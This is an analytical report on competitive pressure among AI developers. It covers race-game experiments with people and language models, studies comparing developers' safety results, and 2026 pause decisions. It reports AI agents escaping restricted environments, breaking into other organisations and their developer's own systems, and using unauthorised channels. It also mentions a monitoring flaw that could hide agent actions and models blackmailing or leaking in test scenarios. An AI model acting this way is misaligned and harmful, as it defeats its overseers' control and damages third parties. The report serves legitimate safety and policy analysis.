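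These results differ greatly from what theory predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In its main version, players make unsafe choices 99% of the time under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap. Real players made unsafe choices in 56% of the first five rounds on average, and the two higher caps made no difference to their behaviour. The model fits people better if its players behave much more randomly. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has cutoffs at which small changes in danger can move firms from racing to pacing. If managers behave at all like the real players, such changes would have a more gradual effect, or no noticeable one.

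### Responding to the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han found no effect of the higher cap, so they looked for other patterns in the data. A player was more likely to make an unsafe choice if the rival had just made one. Among players who had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafely in that round. In another analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

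The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices mainly when both players had been safe in the previous round. After making an unsafe choice, players made slightly more unsafe choices the further ahead they were. The same pattern appears in a simpler analysis that does not separate these situations. This may be because unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start.

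If people copy each other's unsafe choices, one company's decision adds to the pressure on another, and an early decision by one can affect how both behave for the rest of the race. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign the rival's moves at random, and they warn that the patterns do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of competition, because every player had exactly one rival. Measuring that would require some people to play alone or for a smaller prize. In addition, a setback harmed only the player who had it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm rivals and the public. People might take more care if their choices endangered others, or less if they expected a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

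### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. The table shows how often five of these models made unsafe choices under each cap, alongside the evolutionary model's predictions.

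| Cap | Evolutionary model | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the cap rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most: it made unsafe choices in nearly every round under the lowest cap and in almost none under the highest. The effect of this external condition therefore depended heavily on which model was playing. Each figure for the five models in the table comes from only ten races.

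Pham and colleagues also added a sentence to the instructions about how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious version to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-nano the increase was 98 points, while changing the cap never moved its rate by more than about 8. The instruction would therefore account for nearly all of the variance in this model's choices, and the risk for almost none. For Claude Opus 5, the cap alone could account for most of the variance. Telling a model to be bold is also a very direct way to change its behaviour, and a single sentence can't change how a company's managers behave in the same way.

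Two of the models also played in groups. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model simply made more unsafe choices as players were added. But adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer. By the game's formula, if everyone is safe, each player earns 0.33 a round in a group of three and loses 0.2 a round in a group of five. Pham and colleagues therefore do not treat these differences as an effect of group size. The results can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, a question on which the game-theory models differ.

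### Knowing the rules without following the game

Language models may not even keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 685 answers to questions about the race.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
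| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules but usually could not say what they implied for the race in progress. Its choices also changed with the wording. Pham and colleagues told the game as several stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, even though the rules were the same.

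These errors make it hard to interpret a model's choices. If a model's choices don't change when the cap rises, winning may influence them more than the risk does, or the model may not have calculated how much it could lose. The seven models compared with people did not take this detailed test, and larger models may track the game much better than Qwen does. Until those seven are tested this way, their rates of unsafe choices show only how they respond to these particular instructions.

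Another problem comes from having each model play itself. Both copies of Claude Opus 5 were unsafe when the cap was low and safe when it was high, so the rival's previous move indicated the cap. That move had 43% of the predictive weight in a statistical analysis of the model's choices, but this doesn't show that the model was copying its rival. Iooss and Prieur describe this problem with correlated inputs.

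### Comparing models of similar capability

In the race games, the experimenter sets the rules and watches how players respond. To learn what depends on developers, we can instead compare their models at a similar level of capability. Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety tests closely tracked general capability. If we didn't match models on capability, a developer could appear to have made its models safer when it had only made them more capable.

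Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* and found that the link depends on what a test measures. In one test, models judge whether records of AI behaviour are unsafe. Models with more general knowledge tended to be more accurate overall, with a rank correlation of 0.71. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.) But the correlation between general knowledge and how well models recognised harmless records was only 0.16.

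The choice of test also changes which developer looks safest. Wang and colleagues ranked 18 models on three tests and got three different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on a test of whether a model carries out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records. It may have come first partly because it lacked the ability to complete some of the harmful tasks, since that test counts a failed attempt as safe.

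Wang and colleagues compared developers on two other measures. What they call misalignment is how often a model resorts to blackmail or leaks information in fictional scenarios. Jailbreak safety is how well a model keeps refusing forbidden requests when a user tries to get round its safeguards. They measured capability with two knowledge tests: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which asks difficult science questions. The comparison covered 41 model endpoints (particular versions of models that users can reach over the internet) from 12 developers, or 40 endpoints for misalignment.

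Models with similar knowledge scores behaved very differently. Among three that scored well above average, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

### How much the developer explains

To measure the differences between developers, Wang and colleagues ranked the models by knowledge and by safety, and predicted each model's safety rank from its knowledge rank. The gap between the actual and predicted safety ranks shows how much safer or less safe a model was than its knowledge would suggest. They then calculated ε² (epsilon squared), which measures how much of the variation in these gaps is between developers rather than among models from the same developer. It is close to 0 if knowing the developer doesn't help predict a model's gap, and 1 if the gaps differ between developers but not among models from the same developer.

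Among the seven developers with at least three models each (33 models in total), ε² was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreak safety. ε² is the share of variation accounted for by differences between developers, corrected for chance. The correction matters in such a small group because, if the 33 models were assigned to the seven developers at random, differences between developers would still account for about 19% of the variation on average. Before the correction, the shares were 51% and 67%.

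Knowledge explained much less. Across the whole set, its rank correlation was −0.16 with safety on the misalignment test and 0.34 with jailbreak safety, so it explained about 3% and 12% of the variance in the safety ranks. Both estimates are uncertain, and for misalignment the true correlation could be zero or moderately negative. The knowledge score does reflect some capability, since it had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested on them.

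The relationship between knowledge and safety also seemed to differ between developers. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do better on the misalignment test, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.59. Among Qwen's and Mistral's, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do worse, with correlations of −0.90 and −1.00. Extra capability could make behaviour safer at some developers and less safe at others, but each correlation comes from between four and eight models. Mistral had four, and four models would fall in exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24.

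### What the developer effect includes

ε² describes a difference between developers and does not show what caused it. A developer's name stands for its safety training, but also for its data, budget, customers and legal obligations. Some of these are choices, while others are external forces, which is the same difficulty as in the studies of company profits. Wang and colleagues say that their figures do not show a causal share.

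Capability was measured narrowly, which is another reason for caution. MMLU and GPQA test a model's knowledge but not its ability to plan or use tools, so two models with the same score might differ greatly in those abilities. If one developer's models are better at planning, and this affects how they act in the scenarios, the analysis would attribute the difference in behaviour to the developer instead of to capability.

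The study was also exploratory. Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one, and they ran each model only once per test. One pattern in a small sample disappeared when more models were included. Among seven models, those that did well on the harmful-task test tended to do badly at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The differences between developers were more robust. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, ε² ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak safety. So no single developer produced the result, though another set of developers might give a different one.

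Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, also suggest that developers can make a large difference. Its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. One of its researchers credited the gain more to the company's investment in safeguards than to the model's capability. This is an informed judgement about two models, not a controlled comparison, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that jailbreak safety varied widely among models with similar knowledge.

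A developer could produce stronger evidence by training two versions of the same model with different amounts of safety work. The versions would have the same or nearly the same capability, data and customers, so any large difference in behaviour would have to come from the safety work.

### From safer behaviour to less harm

Even that experiment would measure how a model behaves in tests, and a safer model reduces harm only if people cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. Among the more knowledgeable models in Wang and colleagues' study, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, where 1 is safest. If most people who want to cause harm switch to the least safe model, as in the earlier example of five developers, making the safest model even safer will prevent very little harm. The wide gap is therefore evidence that developers' choices affect how safe their own models are. It also helps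 explain why one careful developer may have little effect on the total risk.

Misalignment works differently, because it can cause harm without anyone seeking out the least safe model. A better-behaved AI system makes the company using it safer, even though it does not stop a system prone to blackmail or sabotage at another company. Each developer's choices could therefore reduce the total risk even if its rivals did nothing. The size of the reduction depends on whether behaviour in fictional scenarios predicts behaviour in real use, and on how much damage a misbehaving system could do before anyone stopped it. Wang and colleagues measured neither, and they note that their tests do not estimate harm from models in use.

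## What developers did under competitive pressure

How much harm one developer's care prevents depends partly on how soon a less careful developer offers a model with the same abilities. This gap also roughly measures competitive pressure, because a company with a lead of a few weeks has only those weeks for extra safety work before a rival overtakes it. The gaps were short in 2026. By July, four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. Later that year two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, paused some of their work anyway.

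### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, that the leading model had changed 17 times by July 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so a company that overtakes its own model stays ahead for longer than they show. Losing the lead may matter less than it did, because the jumps from one leading model to the next have become smaller.

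Epoch AI found in May that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, had been an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed models. For example, Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. An older Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months.

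The lag depends on how it is measured. The four-month figure is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level and an open model matching it. But the best closed models gain about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, and at that pace a gap of 8 points takes over six months to close. The forum essay *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. The lag also differs by subject. In cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

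A company that falls behind can lose a lot of money. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) above $65 billion in August. It concludes that the newest open models could do many of the coding and other tasks that had brought in this revenue. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $7.5 billion every six weeks. A six-week delay in training would put only part of this at risk, since the company would keep selling its existing models. If sales fell by a tenth during the delay, the loss would be $750 million, but nobody has published an estimate of the true fraction.

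### How long one company can withhold a capability

The leading developer can hold back a capability only until a rival catches up, which takes roughly as long as the lags above.

| Who catches up | Typical lag | Time gained by a six-week delay | Time gained by a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next leading model | 7 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 weeks |
| The best open-weight model, in general ability | 4 months | 6 weeks | 4 months |
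| The best open-weight model, in cyber ability | 6–7 months | 6 weeks | 6 months |

A short delay by one company can be fully effective, but most of a long one may have no effect because rivals catch up. Even if the leading company stopped for good, customers could buy a model of the same general ability from a rival after about seven weeks, and anyone could download one after about four months. When a model can be downloaded matters more for deliberate misuse, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

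If every developer of closed models held back together, they could do so for four months before open-weight developers caught up, provided that open-weight developers kept up their pace. Their pace might slow, since they can learn from closed models by training on their outputs, which is harder if nobody releases closed models. Gan's follower country, which at first got most of its progress from the leader, slows down for a similar reason. However, all of these lags are averages or medians, and half of the leading models lost their place in less than seven weeks.

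A delay of a few months can still be useful. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's cyber ability trails that of the best closed models by six to seven months. Strong safeguards on the closed models that first had this ability would have given software makers that long to start delivering fixes faster.

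### Anthropic's rewritten promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under the old rules, as Semafor summarised them, the company would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

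Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which no single developer can secure a result that depends on all of them. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic changed the policy because it expected competition to force a choice, but it also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

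An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
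- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for a close competitor with weak safeguards, but in the appendix it does not promise to delay in that situation. Clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare when models hold the lead for about seven weeks, and a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise to match the others. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It kept the appendix in the version that took effect in July.

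*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever competitors do. The company also took on new duties, including regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. One goal was to find ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but its safety work clearly continued after the rewrite.

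The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had even warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, competition in 2026 triggered an exception that Anthropic had written in from the start, rather than breaking a firm promise.

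Commercial interest explains the rewrite as well as Anthropic's own argument does. A company that cared only about revenue would also have wanted to drop a promise to stop training, and it could have given the same public-spirited reason. Telling the two motives apart would require a case in which the safer choice would bring in less revenue.

### Grades for nine companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally. Some of the four had made their promises depend on what competitors do. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used evidence from before 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the pauses later that year.

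Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. No company got more than a C− on plans for preventing an AI catastrophe.

A shared cause such as competition is a natural explanation for four rivals weakening the same kind of promise, although the others may have found it easier to follow once one company had done it. But competing companies' grades also vary widely. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The institute also thinks that each company could improve its score with relatively modest effort, and its first recommendation for xAI is to build a substantial safety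 team. If that is right, competition helps explain why companies avoid promising to stop, but not why some do so much less safety work than others. However, the experts chose their own weights, and the companies differ in budget and customers as well as in attitude.

The index does not count how many promises each company kept, and there seems to be little systematic evidence on that. The closest is the index's previous edition, which also consists of expert grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) summarises that edition's findings. A proper count would have to compare companies' conduct with the original wording of their promises, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it applies.

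### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI said the models communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. AFP reported that nearly 700 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took part (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, August 2026).

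On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A second reason for these measures was early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the level of cyber ability that OpenAI classes as critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Smaller training runs, other research and products continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. The large run restarted on 28 August,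 OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic stopped some work in the same weeks. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

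OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

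During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The table also includes Anthropic's delay in November for comparison.

| Decision | What came before | What stopped | How long |
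|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of critical cyber ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during its own tests | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained internet access | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
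| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | The planned October release | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The incidents explain the timing of the August and September pauses better than general concern about safety does. They also gave OpenAI selfish reasons to stop, so a company with no interest in the public's safety might well have paused too. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own systems and broken into other companies', and carrying on as before would have risked further damage, lawsuits and lost customers.

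But an incident does not determine how a developer responds. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Google and Meta had also reported since July that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Google nevertheless released four models in about seven weeks that autumn. Its incidents may have been less serious, or it may have made changes that it didn't announce. If neither is true, the companies responded differently to similar events because of their own judgement.

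Outsiders could partly check the work done during the September pause. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose maintainers then issued corrected versions. That makes it hard to dismiss the pause as publicity, but it doesn't show that 11 days were enough. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

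It is harder to tell whether safety or commercial interest led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's test results gave OpenAI a reason to do so, because they fell short of a standard that OpenAI itself had set. The decision was also consistent with OpenAI's September promise to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. But customers would have had little use for a model that exceeds its authority, and another incident would have been unusually damaging after two months of bad news. Anthropic released a new model on the day the decision became known, so OpenAI's restraint did not lead its rival to wait.

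### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November is the best test of whether a developer will hold back without being forced to. The company's policy did not clearly require the delay, since Anthropic had close rivals and its promise to delay applies only if it is well ahead or if all its rivals are careful. The delay counts against the view that the February rewrite of the policy simply freed the company to race, because Anthropic chose to delay even though competition had made it unwilling to promise that it would.

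Public pressure could be part of the explanation. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic before his stock options vested, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Within days, Amodei made his first call to pace the frontier. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, as Nolan reported.

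Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in October, in its filing for the share sale. If that was the same delay, the November protests cannot have caused it, though they may have influenced its length, how many employees Anthropic moved to safety work or how Amodei presented it. Coxon's posts came early enough to have contributed to the delay.

Commercial motives are also plausible. In September, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* raised the possibility that the industry's calls for a slowdown were a strategic retreat. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before planned share sales. A company in that position has reason to keep up with its rivals, but also to look responsible to investors who worry about incidents. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement in November. Investors may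 have liked the delay, expected a longer one or thought that six weeks would cost little. The rise suggests that the delay did not alarm them, but it can't show why managers chose to delay.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz only partly agrees. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outsiders have forced its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

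Another part of the November announcement gives a clearer sign of how competition affects developers. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and he suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait on its own, so the wait proposed for everyone is four to six times as long. Competition would explain the difference, since Anthropic would lose less ground to rivals if they had to wait too. A first trial might also be short for practical reasons.

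The pauses with a known length fit the same pattern. One lasted two weeks, another lasted 11 days, and a third has lasted at least six weeks so far, all within the seven weeks that a typical model stays in the lead. Developers may have paused for as long as they could without falling far behind, or the security work may have taken that long. If Anthropic extends its delay well beyond January while its rivals keep releasing models, the first explanation will become much less convincing.

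### What a decision's history can show

Political scientists call this method process tracing. The investigator lists the rival explanations for a decision, works out what each implies about the sequence of events, and looks for facts that fit one explanation but not the others. An explanation fails if its supposed cause came after the decision. It gains support from facts that would be surprising if it were false, such as a delay that the company's own rules did not require.

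Most of the public evidence about how competition affected developers' decisions is weak. The companies' statements fit several explanations, and managers have reasons to describe a forced decision as a free one. Records from before the announcements would help more. If minutes showed that Anthropic had considered a three-month delay and rejected it because Google was close behind, they would be direct evidence of how competition affected that decision.

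Even a perfect history of each known decision would not tell us what share of developers' conduct is due to competition, partly because we hear mainly about developers that paused or publicly changed a policy. Suppose developers in one industry consider holding back 10 times a year and do so five times, while developers in another consider it 100 times and also do so five times. Newspapers would report five pauses in each industry, although developers in the first held back half the time and those in the second only one time in 20. To tell the two industries apart, we would need to know about the decisions to carry on, which companies rarely announce.

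The other reason is that all these cases come from a single year in which every leading developer had close rivals. Because competition hardly varied, it would explain almost none of the variation in developers' decisions even if it had influenced every one. If Anthropic would have delayed its model by six months without rivals, competition shortened the delay by more than three quarters, but nobody could discover this by studying only the actual six-week delay.

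## What the history of other technologies and industries shows

Older technologies show variation in competition that the AI industry lacked in 2026, since some states faced fierce competition and others very little. Aviation and nuclear power also have decades of accident records.

### How competition could fix the path of technology

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe separates claims that people often treat as one. A determinist may believe that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want, that it shapes society, or both. For example, someone could believe that cars transformed cities but that governments might have chosen railways instead. The historian Thomas Hughes's milder idea of technological momentum is that people can steer a technology while it is new but find it much harder once factories, skills and laws have developed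 around it.

Dafoe also proposes a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, that could push technology in a fixed direction even if nobody likes where it leads. A technology that makes its users richer or stronger allows them to outsell or conquer those who refuse it, so the others copy it or decline. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, argues similarly that a higher level of technology raises the chance that a state or culture survives. Leaders may also adopt technology before they start to lose. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that stronger competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up its adoption, because they fear attack or coercion.

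Competition pushes countries or companies to adopt a technology only if it gives a real advantage and rivals can use it. Japan's rulers restricted the making of firearms from the 17th century, when the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. They could keep the restrictions for about two centuries because they faced little threat from rivals. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly.

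Dafoe argues that determinism describes history best on a large scale, across many societies and long periods, while individual decisions matter more in the short run. For example, suppose ten states could each build a dangerous technology, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in any decade. The chance that none of them builds it is 35% after one decade but only 0.5% after five. If diplomacy halves each state's chance of building it, the chance that none does rises to 60% after one decade and 8% after five. Diplomacy therefore makes a large difference over ten years, but after fifty years the technology very probably exists either way.

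### The case that the future of AI is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, argue for determinism about AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They therefore expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, including AI that can replace human workers entirely, in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now.

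Simultaneous invention is the best evidence Barnett and colleagues offer. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

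They add that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, cities built on grids, taxes and a standing army, although their civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a single inventor's decision rarely matters. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. By the same reasoning, one AI developer stopping for good will not prevent a capability from arriving, which is consistent with the short leads described earlier. But nobody was trying to prevent cheap aluminium or the telephone, so these cases can't show what happens when governments or whole professions hold back. The record is also biased, because historians can count the inventions that two people made at once but not the possible inventions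 that nobody made.

Societies converge less closely than their shared inventions suggest, because the same invention can have very different effects in different places. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations share. People in ancient Mexico made wheeled figurines, but they had no large draught animals and did not use carts.

### Whether, when and in what form

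Barnett and colleagues think restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Their examples include the United States' attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas were adequate substitutes. They accept that human cloning looks like a real case of restraint, but point out that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

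They consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else can replace them, and point out that many countries built them. But far fewer did than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection helped limit their spread, as did the difficulty of making the material for a bomb. So the number of countries that got nuclear weapons depended heavily on policy.

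Encryption was much harder to restrict than bombs because anyone with a copy of the software could use it. AI resembles bombs while a leading model is being trained, because that takes large data centres that a government could find and inspect. But once someone publishes or steals the weights, they spread as easily as encryption software did, so a state has a better chance of controlling AI before then.

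Scientists have also delayed a technology to make it safer. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where researchers agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules. The halt did little to postpone genetic engineering, which became a large industry, but it changed how laboratories handled the work. It also required little sacrifice, because the field was small and few people had money at stake.

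Agreements are easier to break secretly when nobody can check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. This case supports the conclusion that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising drew from their games, where teams often broke unverified agreements.

Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible. This is a large concession to anyone concerned mainly with risk, because most proposals for pacing assume that the technology will arrive and try to change when it does and what protections are in place. In Gan's simulations, a year's delay spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger of the same final system. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, argues that protective technologies can be sped up relative to dangerous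 ones, an approach called differential technology development. Even someone confident that the technology will eventually be built could agree with him.

### How institutions shape harm after a technology arrives

A technology can exist for years before it changes much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI on this delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He recommends that governments promote adoption and improve resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks and failures. On this view, hospitals, banks, employers and courts determine much of the harm AI does, because they choose where to use it and what checks to place on it.

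A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains that adoption is slowed because companies have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. It also argues against relying on efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands, because they depend on a single barrier, while a policy of resilience would spread many defences across society.

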